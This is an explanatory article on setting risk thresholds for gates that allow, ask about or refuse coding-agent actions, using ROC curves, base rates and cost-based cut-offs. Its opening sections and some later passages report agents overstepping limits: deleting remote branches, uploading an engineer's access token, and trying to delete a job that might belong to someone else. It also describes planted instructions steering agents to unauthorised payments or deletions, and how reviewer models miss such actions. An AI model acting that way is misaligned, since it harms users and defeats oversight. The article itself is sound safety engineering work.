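# One risk threshold for all agent actions: why it blocks too much and too little, and when to split it

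## What does it mean to put a risk threshold on an agent's actions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, such as reading and editing files, running commands, fetching web pages and sending data to other services. Coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a goal in ordinary language and the agent works out the steps, often dozens of them, most of which the developer has not seen in advance.

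Some of those steps can do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the model took more initiative than the user intended.

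Agent products therefore commonly place a check, or gate, between the agent's choice of an action and its execution. The gate allows each action, refuses it or sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer is often the developer, who then has to answer what *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls a "runtime permission request".

A simple way for a gate to decide which actions to stop is to give each action a risk score, which is higher for actions more likely to be harmful, and stop those that score above a threshold. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the factors such a score should reflect: the type of action (reading, deleting, sending), the data or system it touches, any influence from untrusted content, the chain of delegation behind the request, and departures from the agent's usual behaviour.

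*SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for scientific research agents, calculates a risk score by adding 0.4 if the request is harmful, 0.4 if the combination of steps is risky, and up to 0.2 for unsafe use of a tool. It blocks anything that scores above 0.5. A harmful request that involves only a safe tool call and no risky combination of steps scores 0.4, so it is not blocked. *SciTrace* also tests a stricter threshold of 0.3, which would block this request.

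### One task, step by step

OpenHands is a toolkit for building coding agents. Its documentation, *Security & Action Confirmation*, describes a gate with a single threshold. A component called the security analyzer labels every action LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, or UNKNOWN if it cannot determine the risk. One setting fixes the lowest risk level that requires the user's approval. The default is HIGH, so LOW and MEDIUM actions run while HIGH ones wait. Actions labelled UNKNOWN also wait unless the developer changes that option. For sensitive environments, the developer can lower the threshold to MEDIUM.

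Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a project's login tests fail, and rates the agent's commands with OpenHands' short sample analyzer. The analyzer marks commands such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, as HIGH risk. It marks `curl` and `git clone`, which move data over the network, as MEDIUM, and everything else as LOW.

The agent first lists the project's files, which is labeled LOW, so it runs. It then copies a public library with `git clone`, which is MEDIUM and also runs. Next it tries to delete a folder of old build files with `rm -rf`. The gate pauses the command until the developer reads and approves it, and then the folder is deleted. If the developer had said no, the agent would have received the rejection, with any reason the developer gave, and looked for another approach. Finally, the agent uses `curl` to post the error log to an outside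 debugging site. The log contains a password, but the upload is labeled MEDIUM, so it runs without anyone reviewing it.

OpenHands offers more careful analyzers than this sample, including one that uses a language model, but the sample makes both kinds of error easy to see.

| | The gate lets the action run | The gate stops the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless action** | Correct: the agent lists the files | Over-blocking: the developer has to approve the deletion of old build files |
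| **Harmful action** | Under-blocking: the password leaves with the log | Correct: the gate halts the deletion of a folder that the developer still needs |

"Harmful" here includes actions that the user did not authorise, and it is not always possible to tell from the command alone whether the user authorised it. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the agent uses the same tool to send money to Mallory instead, that is an attack.

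The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate stops, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The two rates have different denominators, which matters because an agent usually takes far more harmless actions than harmful ones.

### Asking is not the same as refusing

Asking about an action and refusing it both stop the action, but some systems distinguish between them. *AgentTrust* (2026) defines a gate with four verdicts: "allow" and "warn" let the action go ahead, "block" refuses it, and "review" passes it to a person or a second policy. In Claude Code, whether the gate asks or refuses depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes one mode, meant for unattended scripts, in which the gate denies almost everything that would otherwise produce a prompt.

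Asking a person about an action takes their attention, makes the agent wait for the answer, and protects only as well as the person answers. Refusing the action interrupts nobody, but nobody is there to correct a mistaken refusal, and the agent has to find another way or give up.

Using an automatic reviewer, a model that answers approval requests in place of a person, can interrupt the user far less often than manual approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an enforced limit on which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. The other 720 needed permission to go beyond it, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After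 four of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The ratios vary with the task and with how restrictive the sandbox is.

The effect of a mistaken refusal is less clear. Anthropic describes it as a single retry, after which the agent usually finds an alternative. Ahad and colleagues found worse effects when they tested a defence called AttriGuard on 14 tasks, with misleading text planted in what the agent read. AttriGuard blocked 13 attempts at the unauthorised action, and in 12 of those runs the agent later completed what the user had asked for. It also blocked nine authorised attempts, and all nine runs ended without the result the user wanted. The sample is small and covers only one defence. The two findings may also differ because of the tasks, since an agent can get around an obstacle in ordinary coding in many ways but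 has few other ways to pay a named person.

Refusals also make a threshold harder to test. A log of an agent running without a gate shows which actions a threshold would have stopped, but not what the agent would have tried next. *agent-risk* (2026) examined two thresholds on a log of 7,200 such runs. If the researchers had treated every refusal as final, they would have approved a gate that failed the study's criteria for harm and task success in live runs. When they restored saved states and let the agent continue after a refusal, their verdicts matched those from the live runs.

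When a person rejects an agent's action without saying more, it is also unclear whether they are rejecting only that action or the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, conclude that tools should let people specify which they mean.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold stops more harmful actions but also more harmless ones. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful actions caught (100% minus the miss rate) on the vertical axis. Each threshold is one point on the curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the gate stops nothing, to the top right, where it is so low that the gate stops everything.

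The points in between depend on the quality of the score. Take an invented gate whose scores for harmless and harmful actions form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres 2.93 standard deviations apart. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% it catches 44% of harmful actions. At 1% it catches 73%, at 5% it catches 90%, and at 20% it catches 98%. As the false alarm rate rises, each additional false alarm brings fewer additional catches. The last step adds only eight percentage points of catches but quadruples the false alarms. Changing the threshold only moves the gate along this curve, and getting a better curve requires a better score.

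Real scores can be much worse. Ahad and colleagues tested the full range of thresholds for a score that measures how far outside content, rather than the user's request, supports an action. They used 24 sets of closely matched authorised and unauthorised actions, with two language models computing the score. At thresholds that flagged no harmless action, the score caught 25% of unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other. A stricter threshold caught 75% and 91.7%, but it also flagged 62.5% and 72.9% of the authorised actions. Flagging actions at random 62.5% of the time would have caught 62.5% of the unauthorised ones on average, so the first model's score was only slightly better than chance at that threshold. The researchers built these cases to be hard to tell apart, so the figures should not be read as typical of deployed gates.

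### Why most prompts are needless

The ROC curve leaves out the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the gate operates at the third point above, where it catches 90% of harmful actions with a 5% false alarm rate. It stops 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. If every stop becomes a prompt, the developer answers about 59 prompts, 9 of them for harmful actions.

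In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of stopped actions that are really harmful is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Here that comes to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. The table shows the same calculation for all four points, assuming everything the gate stops goes to a reviewer. The last column gives the approval rate of a reviewer who rejects every harmful action and approves every harmless one.

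| False alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | Needless prompts per 1,000 actions | Useful prompts per 1,000 actions | Flawless reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44% | 1 | 4 | 18% |
| 1% | 73% | 10 | 7 | 58% |
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 20% | 98% | 198 | 10 | 95% |

Computer security has long had this problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate has much less effect. If it falls from 100% to 70% at the lower false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected staff to soon learn to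 ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

We should therefore expect a high approval rate even from careful reviewers. If only 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, a flawless reviewer behind the same 5% gate would approve 98% of prompts. Anthropic's published rates for Claude Code users, first 93% and then 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), are thus compatible with careful review. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That interpretation may well be correct, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 99% of real requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to mix known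 dangerous prompts in with ordinary ones and measure how often people reject them.

### The problem with a single setting

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found the same tension across the field. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent works, which they judged to give strong security but place the highest burden on users. None of the approaches they examined combined strong security with a low burden. They rated security and burden qualitatively and measured neither. The survey predates August 2026, when Anthropic began making an automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code. That change moves many decisions from a person to a model, but the model still makes both kinds of error.

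Lowering the threshold adds prompts or refusals for harmless actions, and raising it lets more harmful actions through. When all actions share one threshold, either change affects every kind of action. The developer in the login example could have caught the password upload by lowering the setting to MEDIUM, but the gate would then also have prompted them about the public library and every other `git clone`. It would still have prompted them about the old build files.

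## How can one threshold be too strict and too lax at the same time?

In the login example, the gate interrupted the developer over old build files and let a password leave the computer, both at the same setting. A gate can fail in both directions for two reasons. Its score may be poor at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones, whether or not different kinds of action share a threshold. Or the score may distinguish them well within each kind of action but score some kinds higher than others, so that a shared threshold is too strict for some kinds and too lax for others.

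### When the score cannot tell actions apart

An action class is a group of actions that one rule covers, such as edits inside a project or uploads to outside addresses. Within a class, moving the threshold to block fewer safe actions also allows more harmful ones, and vice versa. If both error rates are high in the same class, the problem is the risk score.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates in three products. The researchers gave each agent 128 development and operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, and compared the decisions of the product's automatic reviewer with a list of what each task allowed the agent to change.

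| Product | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% (11 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
| Codex | 7% (6 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |
| Qwen Code | 20% (7 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) |

A useful reviewer would block a much larger share of the unauthorised actions than of the authorised ones. None of these differences is statistically significant, and two of them go the wrong way. The reviewers lacked the information they needed: for 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent's tools had returned contained the rule against them. Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge the same set of recorded actions. Changing the model shifted the balance between the two errors, but even the setup that was best at separating the two kinds of action missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the authorised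 ones.

### Two classes behind one threshold

Now suppose a gate's score works equally well in every class. Of 1,000 actions, 900 are recoverable, like deleting build files that the next build will recreate, and 100 are irreversible, like posting a log to an outside site. In each class, 1% of actions are harmful. The scores of each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Class | Harmless actions | Harmful actions |
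|---|---|---|
| Recoverable (900) | 891, average score 1 | 9, average score 3 |
| Irreversible (100) | 99, average score 0 | 1, average score 2 |

Harmful and harmless actions' scores are separated by two standard deviations in both classes, so both classes have the same ROC curve. In either class, a randomly chosen harmful action outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 92% of the time. The scores differ only in that irreversible actions, whether harmful or harmless, score one point lower, much as the password upload in the login example had a lower risk label than the deletion of old build files.

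For a threshold *t*, the two error rates in a class are

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t* − average harmless score)

miss rate = Φ(*t* − average harmful score),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its centre.

Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 2. Among recoverable actions, this is one standard deviation above the average harmless score. About 16% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the gate stops about 141 of the 891 harmless actions, each with a needless prompt. The threshold is also one standard deviation below the average harmful score, so the gate misses about 16% of the harmful actions, or between one and two of the nine.

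Among irreversible actions, the same threshold is two standard deviations above the average harmless score, so the gate stops about two of the 99 harmless actions (2%) with a prompt. But the threshold is exactly at the average harmful score, so the gate lets half of the harmful actions through. On average, one harmful irreversible action gets through for every 2,000 actions the agent takes.

The developer sees about 152 prompts, and 141 of them are for harmless actions that could have been undone anyway. To the developer, the gate seems far too strict, and the natural response is to raise the threshold.

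### Moving the shared threshold

| Threshold | Needless prompts, recoverable | Harmful recoverable actions missed | Needless prompts, irreversible | Harmful irreversible actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 446 | 2% | 16 | 16% |
| 2 | 141 | 16% | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 20 | 50% | 0.1 | 84% |

Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the needless prompts to about 20, but the gate then misses 84% of the harmful irreversible actions. Lowering it to 1 reduces those misses to 16%, but the developer then has to answer needless prompts about 446 recoverable actions, half of all the harmless ones. A threshold of 1.5 produces about 275 such prompts and still misses 31% of the harmful irreversible actions.

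Any shared threshold is one standard deviation stricter for recoverable actions than for irreversible ones. If the developer kept the threshold at 2 for recoverable actions and set it to 1 for irreversible ones, the gate would miss 16% of the harmful actions in each class and add fewer than 15 needless prompts. Whether those are the best two thresholds depends on how bad each kind of error is.

### What average error rates hide

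Someone who tested this gate on all 1,000 actions together, at a threshold of 2, would find a false alarm rate of 14.5% and a miss rate of 19%. Neither figure suggests that the gate misses half of the harmful actions in one class. The overall miss rate is an average of the two class rates, weighted by how many of the harmful actions each class contains:

0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 19%.

The rarer irreversible actions are, the less they affect the overall miss rate. If they made up 1% of all actions, that rate would be 16%, almost the same as for recoverable actions alone. A ROC curve for the whole set would not reveal the problem either, because a random harmful action scores higher than a random harmless one 91% of the time across both classes combined, compared with 92% within each class.

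A single threshold can catch a much larger share of some types of harmful request than others. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that scores chatbot requests in 14 categories of harm. With one threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall. It caught 88.3% of requests related to grooming but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. The classifier scores each category separately, so a team can also set a threshold for each. That may not help much with chemical weapons, though. Under the same 5% limit, none of the seven other models tested caught more than 65.6% of requests about them, which suggests that such requests are hard to tell from safe ones.

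Anthropic reports a similar spread for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The pooled miss rate would be about 6%, which is a poor estimate of the rate for overeager actions. The 17% figure is based on only about nine misses, and the two sets differ in more than the type of action, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

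### Shared thresholds elsewhere in machine learning

Researchers studied this problem in other systems before AI agents were common. In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) applied the same confidence threshold to every group in five image and text datasets, without telling the model about the groups. As the threshold rose and the model answered fewer cases, its average accuracy improved on all five datasets.

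The group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. In the MultiNLI dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On a dataset of celebrity photos, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the model was wrong about that group more often when it was more confident.

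Part of this gap existed before there was any threshold. To isolate the threshold's effect, Jones and colleagues built a comparison with the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold, but spread randomly across the groups. The real models did worse on the worst group than this comparison did.

The researchers had chosen datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. In the chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lungs also have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains more generally that models are less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, and raising the threshold then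 helped all the groups.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) proves that a shared threshold, whatever its value, lets the model answer the same share of every group only if the scores have the same distribution in every group. In the worked example the distributions differ, and at a threshold of 2 the gate stops 17% of recoverable actions and 3% of irreversible ones. A gate should stop more actions in a class where more of them are harmful, so equal shares are not a goal in themselves. But here both classes have the same base rate of harm, so the difference comes only from where their scores lie.

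Sahoo and colleagues also tested a different confidence score, which reduced the imbalance, but not dependably. On pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, they set a threshold meant to let each of three models answer 80% of cases. With one common score, the share answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. The second score cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, though errors among the answered cases rose by about 2 points. On another dataset, the second score barely changed the shortfall in one of the three models and raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points in all three.

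The closest match to the worked example is a study of chest X-ray models. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 models, each with one threshold for all patients, and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No model differed significantly between the groups at either hospital in how well it ranked X-rays with a condition above those without it, but false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other.

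Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model raised a false alarm on 13 of 100 X-rays without the condition from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 of 100 from White patients. It detected the condition in 50 of 100 affected X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 70 of 100 from White patients. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, these rates imply that the average scores of X-rays with and without the condition are 1.13 standard deviations apart in the first group and 1.11 in the second, which is nearly the same. The difference is that the shared threshold is about half a standard deviation higher relative to the scores of Hispanic or Latino patients. The worked example assumes a shift twice as large.

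This calculation is approximate because it uses medians over many models. The evidence is also stronger for false alarms than for misses, because detection did not differ significantly between racial groups within either hospital. The pattern does not hold for every way of grouping patients. Between age groups, 64 of the 117 models differed significantly in how well they ranked the X-rays, so separate thresholds could not remove the whole difference for those models. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test separate thresholds.

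### Why classes may need different thresholds

A shared threshold can fit badly when action classes differ in where their scores lie, how common harmful actions are, or how much harm a miss does.

A risk score that depends heavily on how an action looks will be high for alarming but recoverable actions and low for ordinary-looking but irreversible ones. There is good evidence for the first half. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for agents, sorted the model's 307 false alarms by hand and found that 44% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. In *Parallax* (2026), a security system for agents blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions when its classifier checked every type of action. The classifier itself caused 14 of these blocks, all on file writes, deletions, emails or web requests. Its developers had trained it on the text of attacks, and it labelled these actions as attacks with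 a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold would not have unblocked them. When the system sent the affected types of action to a different check, it blocked none of the 50.

Low scores for serious actions are harder to document, because the harm may be visible only from the context. *OSGuard* (2026) builds test cases for computer-use agents by keeping the user's instruction the same and changing the environment so that an unsafe action looks like a plausible next step. In one real case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, though it could have been someone else's. In another, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to a public site.

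Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that both errors have the same cause: models react to the wording of an action and have no information about what the user authorised. In tests they cite, models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without that training. Yet one of the trained models deleted a user's account in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as a quality test. These tests covered the agents' own models rather than separate gates, so the comparison with gates is indirect. Anthropic's findings also complicate the argument, because in most of the misses it examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

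The rarer harmful actions are, the smaller the share of prompts that are useful. This holds even if harmful actions score the same in two classes of action, and so do harmless ones. If a threshold misses 16% of harmful actions and flags 16% of harmless ones, 37% of prompts concern a harmful action in a class where 10% of actions are harmful, but only about one in 190 does where 0.1% are. Stopping an action is therefore much easier to justify in the first class, unless the score already takes the base rate into account.

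A missed harmful action does more damage in some cases than in others. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the developer can review those edits in the version history. A password sent to an outside site can't be taken back. A miss rate of 16% might be acceptable for the edits and far too high for the uploads, even if the scores and base rates were identical. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends classifying actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do.

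The best threshold depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. If both are half as harmful in one class as in another, the best threshold is the same for both classes. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) gives a medical example with two groups of patients that differ in this way. Even there, the strategy that looks best on a standard measure for the whole population is not always the one that benefits patients most, because the measure counts a correct detection equally in both groups.

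Differences between classes of action can also cancel out. If uploads were more dangerous than deletions but also received higher risk scores, a shared threshold would already be stricter for uploads, and separate thresholds might change little.

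## Where should a threshold sit, and when is one enough?

Needless prompts and missed harm are different kinds of damage, so a developer has to measure both in the same units to compare them. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the standard way to calculate a threshold from such values. The method applies to classifiers in general and needs little change to work for a gate.

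### Pricing the two errors

Suppose a needless prompt costs *c*, a miss costs *L*, and an action is harmful with probability *p*. Stopping the action is an error only if the action is harmless, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*c*. Letting it run is an error only if the action is harmful, which costs *pL* on average. Stopping is cheaper when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

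The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a needless prompt, so we can set *c*, the weight of a needless prompt, to 1. If a miss is as bad as 10 needless prompts, the gate should stop any action with more than a 9% chance of being harmful. If a miss is as bad as 1,000, the cut-off falls to 0.1%. Nearly all the actions just above that cut-off are harmless, but stopping them is still worthwhile.

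Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. In one well-known set of loan data, turning away a customer who would have defaulted costs a bank nothing and turning away a good one costs 1, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The rule above has a similar flaw if *c* stands for the developer's time, because a useful prompt takes as long to answer as a needless one. Counting *c* for every prompt changes the rule to *pL* > *c*, where *pL*, probability times harm, is the action's expected loss. The cut-off for *L* = 10 becomes 10%, and for *L* = 1,000 it barely changes.

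A miss can do more harm in one case than in another. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it when the payment is legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, but a $10,000 payment if the chance is above 2%.

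This assumes that the gate has a probability, but many risk scores are not probabilities. A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency of harm, so that one in ten actions scored 10% is harmful. A common reason for poor calibration is a change of base rate. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions gives an action a 90% chance of being harmful. If only 1% of the agent's real actions are harmful, the same evidence implies a chance of about 8%, which is below the cut-off for *L* = 10. Elkan gives a formula for this correction, which holds if only the base rate has changed.

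Some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are far too extreme. Elkan recommends finding the threshold for these classifiers by experiment. The Python library scikit-learn has a tool that does this by selecting the threshold with the lowest total penalty, using penalties the user supplies.

If a score is uncalibrated, a cut-off calculated from costs can do worse than a guessed one. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that decide when to offer unrequested help. With uncalibrated probabilities, a cut-off derived from fixed costs found 39% of the moments when help was wanted, and 60% of its offers were right. A cut-off of 0.5 found 92%, and 72% of its offers were right.

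### Allow, ask or refuse

A gate that can both ask a reviewer and refuse an action needs two cut-offs. The theory comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1970 gave classifiers a "reject option", which lets them decline to decide in exchange for a fixed penalty. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the result, the classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss from deciding exceeds that penalty. For a gate, abstaining means asking the reviewer.

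Let a prompt cost *r* whatever the answer, and let a mistaken refusal cost *R*. For an action with probability *p* of being harmful, allowing it costs *pL* on average, asking costs *r*, and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*R*. The cheapest choice is to

- allow the action if *p* is below *r*/*L*,
- refuse it if *p* is above 1 − *r*/*R*,
- ask about it if *p* lies in between.

If asking a reviewer carries a loss of 1, a mistaken refusal 5 and a missed harmful action 10, the gate should allow actions with less than a 10% chance of being harmful, refuse those above 80% and ask about the rest. If the loss from a miss rises to 1,000, the lower threshold drops to 0.1%. The upper one stays at 80% because these figures assume the reviewer is always right, so asking prevents the harm as well as refusing does. If the reviewer wrongly approves one harmful action in ten, the gate should refuse above 67% when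 the loss from a miss is 10, and above 4% when it is 1,000.

Asking is a useful option only if *r* is less than *LR*/(*L* + *R*), which is the condition Hu (2011) gives in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, restated in the terms used here. When *L* is large, this limit is just under *R*, so asking is useful only if a prompt does less harm than a mistaken refusal. Anthropic describes a mistaken refusal as a single retry, which implies a low *R*, perhaps lower than *r*. If so, the gate should never ask. In the AttriGuard test, mistaken refusals left tasks unfinished, which implies a high *R*. The same product could reasonably refuse risky actions outright in one class and ask about them in another.

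The gate's score has to be accurate only near the cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with cut-offs at 20% and 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. But for a class of actions in which a miss is weighted at 1,000, the score has to distinguish a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.2%, and a developer would need thousands of labelled actions to check whether it can.

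### When one threshold is enough

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examines the use of risk scores by judges to decide which defendants to detain before trial. It proves that if the aim is to prevent as much violent crime as possible, net of the cost of detention, the best rule is to detain every defendant whose probability of committing a violent crime exceeds a single threshold, whatever group they belong to. Different thresholds for different groups become optimal only when policymakers add a requirement such as equal false alarm rates.

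Their proof applies the threshold to the true probability and assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that all detentions are equally harmful. For a gate, this means one threshold is enough if the score is calibrated in every action class and each kind of error does the same harm in every class. False alarm and miss rates will usually still differ between classes, but that alone is no reason to split the threshold. The best cut-off depends on the probabilities and the harm from each kind of error, not on how the scores are distributed, as *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) also notes in a study of decisions such as lending and hiring.

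One threshold is also enough if some misses do more harm than others but the score accounts for this. A gate that scores each action by its expected loss can stop everything above *c*, whether the action is an edit with a 10% chance of doing 10 units of harm or an upload with a 0.1% chance of doing 1,000.

If neither condition holds, the gate is comparing the wrong quantity with its threshold. The developer can then set a separate threshold for each class or rescale the scores so that one threshold suits them all. Both lead to the same decisions. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) discusses a blood test for prostate cancer that measures the protein PSA. Older men tend to have more PSA whether or not they have cancer, so a common threshold raises many more false alarms among them. Doctors could set a threshold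 for each age group or, equivalently, convert each man's result to a percentile among healthy men of his age and apply one threshold to the percentiles.

Percentiles correct only for differences in how each class's scores are distributed. A single percentile cut-off gives every class the same false alarm rate, which is the wrong target if a miss does far more harm in one class than in another. A single threshold can fully replace separate ones only if the rescaled score also accounts for each class's base rate and the harm a miss does.

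Separate thresholds can also compensate for errors in estimated probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. When they classified remote-sensing images, using a threshold for each class of data gave a better balance between errors and abstentions.

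In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared scores based on probability with scores based on expected loss in a simulated agent. Of the agent's actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Every gate used the same amount of computing and could run a further check, use a sandbox or ask a person. When the gate ranked actions by probability of failure, 14.75% of tasks included at least one seriously harmful failure, compared with 5.82% when it ranked them by probability times consequence. Ranking by consequence alone lowered that share to 4.38%, but total harm was higher than with probability times consequence.

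Part of the improvement came from more human review, because the expected-loss gate sent 12.6% of actions to a person and the probability gate sent 6.9%. The simulation also assumed how effective each check was. It shows that the reasoning works when its assumptions hold, but it does not measure how deployed gates would perform.

Expected loss can be the same for a small chance of a disaster and a larger chance of a nuisance, and some designers do not want to treat the two alike. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is below a fixed limit and no higher than the loss from holding back. The gate also caps the probability of a loss above that limit.

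### The worked example with prices

The previous section's example has 900 recoverable actions and 100 irreversible ones, whose scores run one point lower. We assign a loss of 1 to a needless prompt, 10 to a recoverable miss and 1,000 to an irreversible miss.

For a shared threshold *t*, the total cost per 1,000 actions is

891[1 − Φ(*t* − 1)] + 99[1 − Φ(*t*)] + 90Φ(*t* − 3) + 1,000Φ(*t* − 2).

The first two terms cover the needless prompts, and the last two cover the misses, with nine harmful recoverable actions at 10 each and one harmful irreversible action at 1,000. The total is lowest, at about 594, when *t* is about 1.4.

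The separate thresholds depend on the odds that an action is harmful, which are 1 to 99 in both classes before anyone looks at the score. A score halfway between the harmless and harmful averages leaves those odds unchanged, and each additional point multiplies them by *e*², or about 7.4. Among recoverable actions, where the halfway score is 2, a prompt is worthwhile once the odds reach 1 to 10. That is 9.9 times the starting odds, so the threshold is 2 + ln(9.9)/2, or about 3.15. Among irreversible actions, where the halfway score is 1, the odds need to reach only 1 to 1,000. That is 0.099 times the starting odds, so the threshold is 1 + ln(0.099)/2, or about −0.16.

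| Gate | Needless prompts | Recoverable misses | Irreversible misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared threshold on the raw score (1.4) | 315 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 594 |
| Best shared threshold on a calibrated probability (0.9%) | 169 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 329 |
| Separate thresholds (3.15 and −0.16) | 70 | 5.0 | 0.016 | 136 |

The separate thresholds are about 3.3 points apart. One point makes up for the lower scores of irreversible actions, and the other 2.3 come from the hundredfold difference in the cost of a miss. If the developer corrects only the scores (the middle row of the table), the gate has accurate probabilities but still assigns every miss the average cost of 109, and its total cost is more than twice that of the split gate.

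The split gate misses more harmful actions than the best shared threshold, but nearly all of its misses are recoverable. Out of every 1,000 actions, the split gate lets through about five harmful ones, or 50% of all harmful actions, while the shared threshold lets through fewer than one, or 8%. Comparing only these overall miss rates would favor the shared threshold, even though it lets through more harmful irreversible actions, about one in 3,600 actions compared with one in 64,000 for the split gate.

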